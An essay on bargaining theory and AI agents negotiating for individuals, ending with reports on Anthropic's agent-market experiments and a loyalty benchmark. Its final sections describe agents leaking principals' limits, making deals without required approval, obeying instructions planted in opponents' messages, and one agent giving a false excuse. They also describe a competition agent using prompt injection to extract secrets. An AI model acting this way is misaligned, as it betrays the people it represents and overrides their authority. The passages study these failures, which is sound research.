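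The scheme needs a subsidy. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.6, the buyer pays 0.5, the seller receives 0.6, and the mediator must supply the other 0.1. The scheme gives each person the whole gain from the trade, so together they receive twice what the trade produces. When both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no voluntary procedure can be efficient with a smaller average subsidy.

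The mediator can't recover the money with an entry fee. A buyer whose value is close to 0 expects to gain almost nothing, so even a small fee would keep her out. The economists Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found schemes that are efficient, need no subsidy, and make honesty best for anyone who expects the others to be honest. But some people would do better by staying out, so the schemes work only if a group can require its members to take part.

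This gives a shared AI system an advantage over separate negotiators. A developer who builds one system for everyone doesn't need each person's consent to every decision, and so could use such a scheme. Some people would lose under it, so a defender of bargaining who cares about consent will reject it.

### When everyone has to agree

*Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a long series of results showing that trade in ordinary markets becomes efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow. A seller who bluffs in a crowded market loses the sale to someone else. But when everyone has to live with the same outcome, agreements become less efficient as the number of people grows.

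Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, consider a yes-or-no decision that needs everybody's agreement. Each person privately knows how much she would gain or lose from a yes, and these amounts are independent across people. Under very mild conditions, the probability that the group agrees when a yes would be efficient falls towards zero as the group grows. This happens even in one of their examples where everybody knows that a yes would be efficient.

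Suppose a new lift would cost €400 per owner, and each owner's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere from nothing to €1,000. In a large building the lift is almost certainly worth having, because the average value will be close to €500. But an owner who has no use for it will agree only if she pays nothing. Any other owner's AI system can claim that its owner has no use for the lift either, and among hundreds of owners, one such claim will hardly ever decide whether the lift goes ahead. So the group can't charge anyone much more than it charges the owner with no use for the lift, and can't raise the money. But in a building with three owners, someone who understates her value runs a real risk of losing the lift.

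A compulsory charge of €400 would pay for the lift, though about 40% of the owners would rather keep their money. The assumption that owners' values are independent also matters. If their values tend to be high or low together, a scheme can in theory recover most of the loss by checking each owner's statement against the others. But the designer needs to know how the values are related, and the owners must be willing to accept gambles.

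Agreement can fail even when nobody has private information. Dixit and Olson (2000) point out in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?* that if bargaining is really voluntary, people first decide whether to take part, and only those who do bargain.

Suppose ten owners could buy a €1,000 garden bench, and everyone knows that each of them values it at €300. Four owners are enough to pay for it. If exactly four take part, each pays €250 and gains €50, while the other six gain €300 without paying, so each owner would rather leave it to others. In the equilibrium where all ten behave alike, each takes part with a probability of about 13%, and they buy the bench only about 3% of the time. There are also equilibria in which exactly four take part and the bench is certain to be bought, but the owners have no obvious way to decide which four.

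Dixit and Olson likewise find outcomes ranging from extremely inefficient to fully efficient in their model. Even very small transaction costs eliminate the efficient equilibrium, though Dixit and Olson outline a form of coercion that would restore efficiency. Paltseva and Ellingsen, in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, reach a similar conclusion for people who can make contracts about their behaviour. The outcome is always efficient with two people, but when there are more than two and participation is voluntary, some situations have only inefficient consistent equilibria.

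Krier expects that when a factory wants to increase its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents will form a coalition in a nanosecond, which he thinks would solve the collective action problem. In his example the factory has to pay the residents, so each has a reason to join. If the residents had to pay the factory, each would have a reason to stay out and breathe the cleaner air for free, however quickly their agents could join.

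### Three firms and no stable deal

Varouj Aivazian and Jeffrey Callen found a different problem in 1981. *The empty core in the Coase theorem* (Guzzini and Palestrini, 2009) sets out their example. Two factories, A and B, emit smoke that raises the costs of a laundry, C. The law lets the factories pollute, and the firms can make any agreements they like at no cost.

| Firms that make an agreement | Joint profit | Gain over operating separately |
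|---|---|---|
| None | $3,000 (A), $8,000 (B), $24,000 (C) | – |
| A and B | $15,000 | $4,000 |
| A and C | $31,000 | $4,000 |
| B and C | $36,000 | $4,000 |
| All three | $40,000 | $5,000 |

The three firms gain the most in total if the laundry pays both factories to close. But however they divide the $5,000 gain, the two firms with the smallest shares get at most $3,333 between them, and they could get $4,000 by making their own agreement. That agreement isn't stable either, because the firm left out can offer one of the two a better deal. The core is economists' term for the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on, and here it is empty.

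Majority voting on Mishra's profile has the same structure, since whichever output wins, some majority prefers another. So a cycle can appear among purely self-interested bargainers, with no vote and no collective ranking, which is good evidence for the relocation claim. The cycle also depends on liability law. If the factories are liable for the smoke, the laundry can insist that they close. They can't afford to buy its permission to stay open, because together they can earn only $15,000 and would cost the laundry $16,000.

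Coase replied to Aivazian and Callen the same year in *The Coase Theorem and the Empty Core*. He worked through six rounds of broken agreements, in which each new pair split its gain equally. The average profits settled at about $4,333 for A, $9,333 for B and $25,333 for C. All three would do better under one of Aivazian and Callen's three-way agreements, which gives them $4,750, $9,750 and $25,500. Coase thought it peculiar to assume that the firms could break their contracts at will. If a factory had to pay $10,000 for reopening, and the laundry $20,000 to a factory it left out of a new deal, nobody would want to break the three-way agreement.

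This is convincing, and software that enforces agreements automatically should make it more so. But penalties protect whichever contract the firms sign first. If B and C sign a binding agreement before A can react, they secure a gain of $4,000. Bringing A in later adds only $1,000 for all three to share, so A gains less than $1,000, compared with $1,750 under the three-way agreement. The result is still efficient, but the division of the gains depends on which firms sign first.

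Coase also doubted the value of studying a world without transaction costs. Aivazian and Callen answered in 2003 that realistic costs can make matters worse. Guzzini and Palestrini show that the effect depends on how the costs grow with the size of the group. Suppose any agreement costs a flat $2,000 to make. Each pair then gains $2,000 and all three gain $3,000, so an equal division is stable, and AI agents that removed the cost would make that division unstable. If an agreement among three costs far more than one between two, as it often does among people, cheaper negotiation helps. Guzzini and Palestrini also find that firms may stick to a three-way agreement if breaking deals damages their reputations enough, although this doesn't guarantee that they will reach one.

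### Krier's homeowners' club

Krier's scheme is meant to prevent hold-outs by combining homeowners' private minimum prices into one offer to a property developer. The owners would run it as a voluntary club, and if the deal goes through, each would be paid the same "common clearing price". He argues that owners therefore do best to report their minimums honestly, because an owner who overstates hers may prevent the deal and won't be paid more.

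When every owner is paid the same price, an owner who thinks her minimum might be the highest has a reason to overstate it. Suppose nine owners would accept €10,000 each and the tenth would accept €50,000. A common price that satisfies all ten has to be at least €50,000, so the tenth owner's figure sets it, and she is paid more if she says €60,000. A common price can also block a sale that would benefit everyone. The ten minimums add up to €140,000, so a developer willing to pay €300,000 could pay every owner more than her minimum, but the club would ask for €500,000. The club could instead pay each owner her own stated minimum, but then all ten would have a reason to exaggerate.

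Honesty is each owner's best strategy if the developer names the price before anyone answers and the sale goes ahead only if every owner accepts. But such a sale will rarely happen in a large group. If each owner's minimum is equally likely to be anywhere up to €100,000 and the developer offers each of them €80,000, ten owners will all accept about 11% of the time. Fifty owners will all accept only about once in 70,000 times, even though the offer is €30,000 above the average minimum. Mailath and Postlewaite's result implies that a cleverer formula can't solve this problem for large groups as long as everyone keeps a veto and the values are independent.

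The club deals with one kind of hold-out. When owners negotiate one after another, the last can wait until the rest have signed and then demand most of what remains. Club members can't do this because they all answer at once. But because Krier wants membership to be voluntary, an owner can stay outside and wait for the members to agree, which is Dixit and Olson's problem again.

One of his two further remedies is an "option fee" modelled on a tax proposed by the economist Arnold Harberger, under which owners regularly pay a percentage of the price they claim. Suppose a single buyer's offer is equally likely to be anywhere up to €1 million, and an owner must sell if the offer reaches her stated price. If her true minimum is €500,000, she does best to state €750,000 when there is no fee. A one-off fee of 50% of the stated price would bring her down to €500,000. But the same fee would lead an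 owner whose true minimum is €800,000 to state €650,000, so she might have to sell for less than her home is worth to her. An owner will state her true minimum only if the fee rate equals the chance that a buyer will pay that minimum, and nobody can set that rate without already knowing the minimum.

Krier's other remedy would make any coalition that vetoes a project reimburse the people who lose by the veto, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. The tenants then have a reason to exaggerate their losses. Charging each person for the effect of her statement on everybody else could remove that reason, but these payments generally don't sum to zero.

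Both remedies make owners pay to refuse, which takes away part of the veto that was supposed to make bargaining fairer than an aggregate target. They could still be good policy, since a neighbourhood may reasonably decide that nobody should be able to block housing for free.

### Proof and commitment

The best reply to these results is that AI agents, unlike people, may be able to prove what their principals value and make binding commitments to act in a certain way if others do the same. A central assumption of the theorems about private information would then fail, and free riding and broken coalitions might become easier to prevent.

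The work on commitment began with the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz, who proposed program equilibrium in 2004. Each player submits a program to play for her, and the programs can read each other's source code before they act. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. Neither can gain by submitting anything else, because the other program would then defect.

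If cooperation depends on two programs being identical, a single extra space would end it, and two companies are unlikely to write identical programs. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate each other instead. A simulating program treats two opponents alike if they behave alike, but simulating programs need some way to avoid simulating each other forever. Reading another agent's code doesn't guarantee good results either. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, show several counterintuitive results about agents that can see each other's code, whatever programming language their designers use.

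Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton extended this approach to private information in 2023. In their model, an agent can disclose its private information on condition that the other agent makes a suitable commitment. In the earlier example, a seller whose value is 0.5 and a buyer whose value is 0.6 fail to trade under the best ordinary procedure. If the buyer proved her value, the seller could demand 0.59. But if her agent discloses the value only to a program committed to splitting the gain, they can trade at 0.55. DiGiovanni and Clifton give conditions under which an efficient outcome of this kind is an equilibrium.

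This works only if agents can check one another's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical, and that different agents may implement their commitments in incompatible ways. Companies have commercial reasons to keep their models secret. Even with full access, nobody can yet reliably predict what a large neural network will do by reading its parameters. The other side also has to know that the program it inspected is the one running.

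Cryptography can help with secrecy. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) describes a scheme in which someone irrevocably commits to secret information and later proves statements about it. An agent could use such a scheme to prove that it had applied the agreed rule to its principal's number without revealing the number. But the proof would show only that the agent had used the number it committed to, not that the number was true. No institution can certify that a quiet street is worth €500 to an owner in the way that a bank can certify how much money she has.

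An agent that has observed its principal for years might estimate how much she values an outcome better than anyone, and other agents might trust its estimate. The principal would then have a reason to mislead her agent, for example by complaining about noise that doesn't bother her. Faking years of behaviour is harder than stating a false number, so relying on agents' estimates would probably reduce lying, but we still couldn't assume that values are known.

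She may not want her agent to prove anything, either. Shahidi and colleagues expect consumers' agents to withhold some information strategically to get better prices. If proof is possible, though, buyers who place a low value on a product will prove it to get a discount, and sellers will conclude that anyone who stays silent can afford to pay more. People who would rather keep their preferences private could then face higher prices.

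Even with perfect proof and commitment, some conflicts would remain. Results like Tennenholtz's show that many outcomes can be equilibria, including very unequal ones, so agents still need to agree on which to aim for. They can also use commitments to avoid contributing. One of the ten owners could have her system provably commit, before the others, never to pay for the bench. The other nine would still gain by buying it, so they would pay and she would use it for free, unless their systems had already committed to refuse in that case.

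## Who sets the starting position

When Ana and Ben divide 20 hours on their rented computer, and neither gets anything without a deal, Nash's solution gives them ten hours each, for utilities of 10 and 5. Now suppose Ben would get a utility of 4 without a deal, which is what eight hours on the computer are worth to him. Nash's solution then maximises u₁(u₂ − 4) instead of u₁u₂, which gives Ana a utility of 6 and Ben 7. This is equivalent to giving Ben eight hours first and splitting the other twelve equally. He ends up with 14 hours instead of ten, although neither their preferences nor the computer has changed.

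| Solution | Ben's fallback is 0 | Ben's fallback is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Nash | (10, 5) | (6, 7) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (11.1, 4.4) | (7.2, 6.4) |
| Egalitarian | (6.7, 6.7) | (4, 8) |
| Utilitarian | (20, 0) | (20, 0), which Ben would refuse |

Ana's utility falls by 4 under Nash's solution when Ben's fallback rises. Switching from Nash's solution to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution changes it by only about 1. Whoever sets the fallback can therefore affect her share more than whoever chooses between the two solutions.

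This matters for legitimacy, the quality that gives people bound by an outcome reason to accept it even when they lose. Ana has a practical reason to accept (6, 7), since she gets nothing if she refuses. But the justification for giving Ben more than twice as many hours as her is that he started with 4, and she can reasonably ask why he did.

### Property, law, wealth and threats

Ben's 4 could have several sources. The rental contract might give him the first eight hours whenever the two disagree, or a court might read it that way. He might own the flat where the computer is and be able to use it while Ana is out. Or he might be able to afford to rent another machine, which after the fee would be worth as much to him as eight hours on this one. Nash's formula uses only the number, so all of these lead to the same agreement.

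Threats can change the number too. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory to cover them. Each person first chooses what she will do if they don't agree, and the two threats together determine the fallback.

Suppose Ben is counting on that other machine. Ana could book it before he does and leave it idle, though this would make her 2 worse off. The fallback would then be (−2, 0) instead of (0, 4), and Nash's solution would move from (6, 7) to (9, 5.5). Ana therefore gains 3 by threatening to book the machine, as long as Ben believes her, even though carrying out the threat would hurt her. The threat works because Ben would lose the equivalent of eight hours if she carried it out, while she would lose only two.

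The economists Esteban and Sakovics describe the fallback in standard theory as the outcome of a presumably wasteful interaction that follows disagreement. The prospect of that waste can affect the deal even if the waste never happens. Between people, threats like Ana's often fail because nobody believes she would pay for a machine she can't use. If her AI system can prove that it has committed itself to book the machine, Ben's system has to take the threat seriously. The technology that makes promises between AI agents more reliable would also make their threats more credible.

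### Matthew's trumpet

Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objected to treating the results of such bargaining as fair. He was responding to a 1955 book in which the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to divide evenings between two musicians, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. Matthew would rather they both played at once than that neither did, while Luke would rather have silence. This gives Matthew an advantage if they can't agree, and Braithwaite gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

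Rawls changed the instruments in the example, making Matthew a jazz drummer who doesn't care whether Luke plays his violin. By the same analysis, it would then be fair for Matthew to play whenever he likes. Rawls thought that "to each according to his threat" was "hardly the principle of fairness". He did not object to the mathematics, or to using it to predict what egoists will do. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he repeated that distribution by threat advantage is not a conception of justice.

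A defender of bargaining can reply that an agreement that ignores Matthew's power may leave him worse off than no agreement, and if it does, he won't sign it. Rawls's account doesn't solve this problem, because it assumes people are close enough in power that nobody can dominate the others. But his objection still applies to anyone who judges the result from outside. A court, or a company that writes the protocol for AI negotiations, can't infer from Luke's signature that 17 evenings is a fair share.

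Rawls wanted people to settle in advance how to judge complaints about their institutions, knowing that the same principles would bind them in future situations they couldn't foresee. He thought we should judge the system of rules behind transactions rather than demand that each one be just in isolation. In his later *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he held that a fair agreement on basic institutions must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up over a society's history. Otsuka (2025) quotes the book on this point in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*. Rawls's benchmark in the book is an equal division of income and wealth.

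So a follower of Rawls would look at the laws on property, inheritance and tax that determine what people bring to their deals. If those laws were just, she could leave alone most of the deals that Ana's AI system makes.

### Baselines without a vote

Other writers have looked for a starting position that people wouldn't have to choose together. Buchanan started from what each person could hold without any agreement. In *Continuing Contract and the Status Quo*, a chapter of *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines two people who raid each other and defend themselves. Once the effort this takes is deducted, A has 10 units of goods and B has 2, which Buchanan calls the natural distribution. If they agree to disarm, each saves 5 units, so A ends up with 15 and B with 7.

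The natural distribution still matters after the agreement. Suppose A comes to think that he and B are now equally strong, and that a return to fighting would leave each with six. He may then accept a change to 13 for himself and 9 for B, because he doubts that B will respect the old terms for much longer. Dividing the gains over the new fallback equally would give each of them 11, so A concedes half the difference between his old share and 11.

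Buchanan's baseline requires no judgement about who deserves what, so it requires no collective decision. But it rewards A for being good at raiding. David Gauthier rejected it for this reason in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). The blog post *24. Morals by Agreement* (2009) reproduces his argument: if you seize what I have produced and then propose a deal, "I may be compelled to accept, but I will not voluntarily comply". Gauthier therefore allows people to bargain only from positions that they didn't gain by making others worse off.

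Under this rule, as Lehning (1990) explains in *Right Constraints?*, I may not worsen your situation unless I have to in order to avoid worsening my own. I worsen it if I leave you worse off than you could have expected to be in my absence, so failing to help you doesn't count. If A and B would have 8 and 6 units without any raids, equal gains from that position would give them 12 and 10, instead of 15 and 7. The rule also excludes Ana's threat to book the other machine, because Ben could have hired it if she hadn't been there and she didn't need it to protect herself. But it lets Ben keep the advantage of being able to afford the machine, however poor Ana is.

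Gauthier's rule is harder to apply to conflicts over shared space, because someone still has to decide whose absence to use as the baseline. If the delivery company in Krier's example did not exist, the child with asthma would have clean air. But if the child's family did not live there, the company could use the street for free, so it can say that a detour worsens its own position.

Gauthier also had a practical reason for his rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, contractarians like him hold that a contract can secure cooperation only if its starting point is fair. People who feel cheated break their agreements when they can. This reason weakens if software enforces the agreements, since B will then hand over the goods even if he resents the terms. The moral objection to raiding remains, but A would have less to gain from respecting it.

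Nozick argues that whether people are entitled to what they have depends on how they got it. Ben is entitled to his money if he acquired it fairly or received it voluntarily from someone who was entitled to it, and so on back to the first owner. The first owner's claim must not have left others worse off by depriving them of the use of the thing. If Ben's money passes this test, he may bargain from the position it gives him, and Ana can't object merely because she has less.

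Nozick's baseline is hard to apply because much land and wealth has changed hands through conquest, fraud and slavery. Nozick accepted that societies should correct past injustices, and thought this might temporarily require a more extensive state, but he left open how to do it. No AI system can trace a chain of ownership that nobody recorded. A society that wanted to use his baseline would have to decide how far back to look and what to do about the gaps, and its members would disagree about both.

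### What a veto protects

Buchanan also insisted that reform has to begin with the rules now in force, whatever we think of them: "We start from here". He denied that this was a defence of those rules. In Liberty Fund's discussion of his work, Peter Boettke reads him as using the status quo as a starting point for analysis without giving it moral weight.

Requiring everyone's consent for every change protects the status quo in practice, even under an approach that gives it no moral weight. Critics have argued that, on Buchanan's approach, abolishing slavery would have required the slave owners' agreement. That requirement could leave the slaves without a remedy.

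Rae's *The Limits of Consensual Decision* (1975) makes this objection to unanimity in general. It criticizes, among others, Buchanan and Tullock, who wrote in *The Rule of Unanimity*, a chapter of their 1962 book, that a rational person would always support unanimous consent if reaching decisions took almost no time or effort. AI agents might make decisions that easy, but Rae argues that a universal right of consent is impossible even in theory.

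Consider a factory whose chimney smokes over nearby homes. If a ban needs unanimous support, the factory can block it, and the residents breathe smoke they never agreed to. If smoking needs unanimous support, the residents can block it, and the factory has to stop without its consent. Both sides can't have a veto over the outcome, because the factory must either smoke or not. They can both have a veto only over changes, which is most useful to whoever likes things as they are. Rae notes that such a rule would let him keep his twenty-seventh fur coat when selling it could feed your sick child.

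In a passage that Rae quotes, Buchanan and Tullock reply that the residents could pay for a filter. They argue that if organising is free and the smoke harms the residents enough, they will do so, and that if no deal is possible, the harm was "only apparent and not real". Rae calls this mistaken, and a numerical example suggests why. Suppose the filter costs €50,000. The residents would want €100,000 to put up with the smoke, but they are poor and can raise only €30,000 to stop it. If the factory has the right to emit smoke, it carries on. If the residents have the right to clean air, the factory fits the filter, because that is cheaper than paying them. Bargaining is free and perfectly informed in both cases, and the smoke is equally harmful, so the lack of a deal in the first case can't show that the harm isn't real.

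Rae admits that other decision rules have many of the same faults. Majority voting can also miss improvements that would benefit everybody, and it is open to manipulation. But unlike unanimity, simple majority rule treats keeping the present arrangement and changing it alike.

### Default rights and the return of aggregation

Krier accepts much of this. His advocates can't start negotiating about noise until somebody has decided whether people have a right to make it or a right to quiet. In his example, a poor farmer who needs cash now may sell a rich factory the right to pollute for very little. People also tend to demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it, which economists call the endowment effect. Krier leaves open whether an AI agent should correct for this tendency or represent it faithfully. He calls the decision about who starts with which right "a normative,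 collective choice".

Krier thinks the right place to start is the many default rights that courts have worked out over centuries, and that democratic politics should change them where needed. He admits that democratic institutions are often slow and captured by special interests, but he hopes that AI agents will improve them by representing people's policy views continuously and not only at elections.

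This proposal is sensible for a government, but it is a large concession for someone defending the five-premise argument. A legislature that assigns default rights has to combine its citizens' preferences, so the aggregation problem returns before the bargaining begins.

The problem may even come back in a worse form, because default rights affect who ends up richer. Suppose Cleo has a share in the computer too, each of the three cares only about her or his own hours, and they vote on how many hours each may claim if they can't agree. A division that gives Ana 10 hours, Ben 10 and Cleo none loses to one that gives Ana 12 and Cleo 8. That loses to one that gives Ben 8 and Cleo 12, which loses to the original division. Any division can be outvoted, because two of them can always gain by taking hours from a third who has some. If premise 2 makes every aggregate target arbitrary, it also makes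 the result of this vote arbitrary, along with every bargain that starts from it.

Not every question about rights is like this. A choice between a right to make noise and a right to quiet has only two options, so it can't produce a cycle. People's preferences about when quiet should begin are often single-peaked, and majority voting handles such preferences well. General rules also help, since someone who hosts parties this year may have a baby next year and doesn't know which rule she will prefer. These are good reasons to expect a democracy can assign many default rights sensibly. They are also reasons why premise 2 is too strong, and a developer can use them to defend an aggregate target.

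If people bargained over default rights instead of voting on them, they would need a fallback in case they failed to agree. Bargaining over that fallback would require another one, and they could stop only at a position that people can hold without anyone's agreement. This is Buchanan's natural distribution, in which the strong hold more. The alternative is to adopt a moral principle, such as Gauthier's or Nozick's, but someone then has to interpret it and apply it to people who reject it. A defender of individual alignment who wants to avoid collective choice altogether therefore has to let either force or somebody's moral judgement set the starting position.

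Even a good democratic decision needs protection from the people who hold power. Krier discusses a problem he attributes to the economist Daron Acemoglu: a ruler can't credibly promise not to take back a right tomorrow, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against the state. Krier expects public records of agents' negotiations to make taking back rights politically riskier. That would help more in countries where voters can punish the government.

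### Living with an imperfect baseline

Defenders of bargaining can point out that an aggregate target also requires prior decisions, which Seth Baum lists as whose values count, how to measure them and how to combine them. Whoever makes those decisions influences the result, just as whoever assigns default rights does. This is a fair reply to critics who treat the starting position as a problem only for bargaining. But it shows only that both designs have the problem, and the original argument was supposed to show that bargaining is better. Some aggregate targets are also less vulnerable to threats. In the table, the utilitarian solution stays at (20, 0) whatever Ben's fallback is, so Ana can't change it by threatening to book his other machine.

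Another reply is that a society can revise its default rights a few at a time. A court can strengthen the right to quiet without reconsidering who owns the land, and a legislature can reverse the change if it works badly. A mistake in the single objective of a powerful AI system could affect everything at once and might be much harder to correct. Krier would let people keep some rules, such as basic property rights, stable by mutual agreement and continue to renegotiate others, such as parking rules. He notes that constant renegotiation of property would discourage investment.

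This is a real advantage, but revision by consent only works if the people who benefit from the present rules have some reason to give way. In Buchanan's example, A accepts 13 units instead of 15 because he fears that the old terms won't last. Buchanan adds that as long as A trusts the authorities to enforce his rights, he won't volunteer any change. Automatic enforcement would increase that trust. The better AI systems become at enforcing existing rights, the more a society will have to rely on legislation rather than bargaining to revise those rights.

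The defender can also say that consent has some moral weight even when the baseline is unfair. Suppose Ana agrees to (6, 7) and later decides that Ben never deserved his fallback of 4. She has still given her word, and Ben has planned his week around it. Buchanan thought that people are bound by their agreements even if they later find the terms unfair. He also thought that this obligation is weaker, and perhaps absent, for people who inherit rules from earlier generations. Since most default rights are inherited, his distinction supports individual deals better than the default rights those deals start from.

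The force of Ana's consent depends partly on why her alternative was so bad. If Ben just had more money, most people would expect her to keep the agreement, though they might favour higher taxes on people like him. If he had threatened to break her equipment, they wouldn't expect her to keep it, and a court could set it aside for duress. Some cases fall in between, such as a landlord who didn't cause a housing shortage but charges as much as it allows. Ana's consent shows that she preferred the deal to her fallback, and it gives Ben some claim to rely on her. It doesn't commit her to the rule that gave him the better fallback, so she can let him have his 14 hours and still vote to change the rule.

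## Unequal agents in AI negotiation

Even if Ana and Ben started from the same fallback, Ana could come away with less because Ben's AI system was the better negotiator. Nash excluded this possibility by assuming that the two people had equal bargaining skill. But aligning an AI system to each person doesn't ensure that the systems negotiate equally well. If they don't, people's shares will depend partly on which system they have.

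### A market for colleagues' belongings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this on its own staff. *Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents did all the trading. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees of the San Francisco office, for less than ten minutes each, about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings on Slack, the company's chat platform, and made offers and counteroffers in ordinary language. They did this without consulting the employees, who met afterwards to exchange the goods.

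The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. Most participants said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another was negotiating over a day out with an employee's dog and excused a slow reply by writing that it had been busy moving house.

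Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, without telling participants how they differed. In two of them, including the one whose deals participants carried out, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The table compares the two models. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the models were equally good.

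| Measure | Opus compared with Haiku | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, when selling | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, when buying | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

The average price was about $20, so a stronger model was worth roughly an eighth of the average price to a buyer or seller. Some gaps were much larger. A Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Anthropic warns that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities.

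Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and once Anthropic accounted for this, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Buyers who gave it didn't pay less either. Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's prompts affect how well their agents perform, so the question is still open. But in this market, people with a weak agent couldn't make up for it by giving it tougher instructions.

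### Losing without noticing

People with Haiku agents got worse deals, but Anthropic found that they didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals on a scale from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Opus agents' deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals averaged 4.06.

These averages are weaker evidence than they look. If one end of the scale stood for the buyer and the other for the seller, ratings of prices that favoured an Opus buyer would fall on one side of 4, ratings of prices that favoured an Opus seller would fall on the other, and the two would cancel out in the average.

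Participants also ranked the bundles of goods they got in the four markets. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the bundle they got with Opus and 11 the one they got with Haiku. At least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus bundle for the difference to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate preference for the stronger model.

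However, these participants had more information than ordinary users would, because Anthropic showed them the results of all four markets before they answered. Someone whose agent sells her bike for $38 doesn't normally find out that another agent would have sold it for $65.

Undetected differences between agents are a problem for anyone who defends bargaining by appealing to consent. If Ana hires a cheap lawyer to face an expensive one, she at least knows it, and she can look for a better lawyer or settle for a modest result. If she doesn't know that her AI agent is the weaker one, she may still have consented to the deal, but her consent is poor evidence that the terms are reasonable.

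### Books across six offices

In a follow-up experiment, *Project Swap* (2026), Anthropic tried to measure how well agents understand the people they represent. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, had a five-minute chat with Claude about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. They also ranked ten books so that Anthropic could check whether their agents would rank the books the same way.

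The agents put 61% of the pairs in the same order as their principals did, which is about 27 of the 45 pairs that ten books make, on average. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though guessing would have got 22 or 23 right. Anthropic also found that the market fell short mainly because the agents lacked information about the participants, not because they traded badly. So an agent can negotiate well and still misread its principal's taste, even when that taste is well defined.

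Anthropic then reran each trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The French technology site Clubic gives the main figures in *Les agents IA négocient à votre place, mais qui fixe les règles*. Two hundred and one employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to try to ensure everyone left with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Yet ruthlessness improved an agent's score by only 0.02, while using Opus instead of Haiku improved it by 0.12. Colliander (2026), in *AI ska förhandla din lön*, describes the scale as running from 0 to 1.

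Anthropic calculated the score from Claude's ranking of the books, not the participant's own, so it measures how well an agent got what Claude thought its principal wanted. If Claude was wrong about nearly four pairs in ten, a stronger negotiator probably benefited participants by less than 0.12.

### Loyalty under pressure

Agents can also fail their principals by giving away secrets or agreeing to things without permission. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) based a test for these failures on the law of agency, which defines the duties a human agent owes the person she acts for. An AI agent passes only if it reaches the right outcome, stays within its authority, and reveals nothing it should keep confidential.

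The test combines 252 everyday situations, such as refunds and hospital bills, with seven ways the other side might behave, for a total of 1,764 negotiations. A simulated principal sets a limit and says which offers the agent may accept alone and which need approval. In 30% of the situations, the principal tightens the limit partway through. In 10% of the negotiations, no acceptable deal exists and the agent should walk away. The other side's concessions follow a fixed script, so every model faces the same opponent.

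Suppose a tenant would settle for €400 of her deposit, and a faithful agent could get back at most €900. A simple rule-based agent that Liu wrote as a reference captures 70% of such a range on average, which here would mean €750. If the same agent adds one sentence revealing her minimum, the landlord offers €400 and won't go higher.

Liu tested 17 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

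| Result | Range across the 17 models |
|---|---|
| Passed the test | 6% to 75% |
| Revealed the principal's limit | 2% to 80% |
| Agreed to a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2% to 23% |
| Followed an instruction planted in the other side's message | 5% to 57% |
| Share of agreements that breached at least one duty | 18% to 96% |

Across all the models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty, so closing a deal is weak evidence that an agent served its principal. Larger models tended to do better than smaller ones from the same family, but none of these trends was statistically significant. Liu tried better prompts and a software guard on one model, and neither helped much.

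These figures probably overstate the danger for people who use the best commercial agents. Liu didn't test any closed models, and switched off or limited the reasoning that many models do before they answer. Some of the models were very small. The scripted opponent exploits every slip, while today's AI negotiators often fail to use the other side's limit even when they have learned it. The figures may be a better guide to the cheap agents that people on low incomes would use.

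Some real opponents exploit such weaknesses. Clubic reports that Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents over employment contracts, leases and similar matters in a competition at MIT. One of the most effective agents got opponents to reveal private information through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that another AI system will read. Colliander reports that warm agents also did better in the same study.

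### From bicycles to contested values

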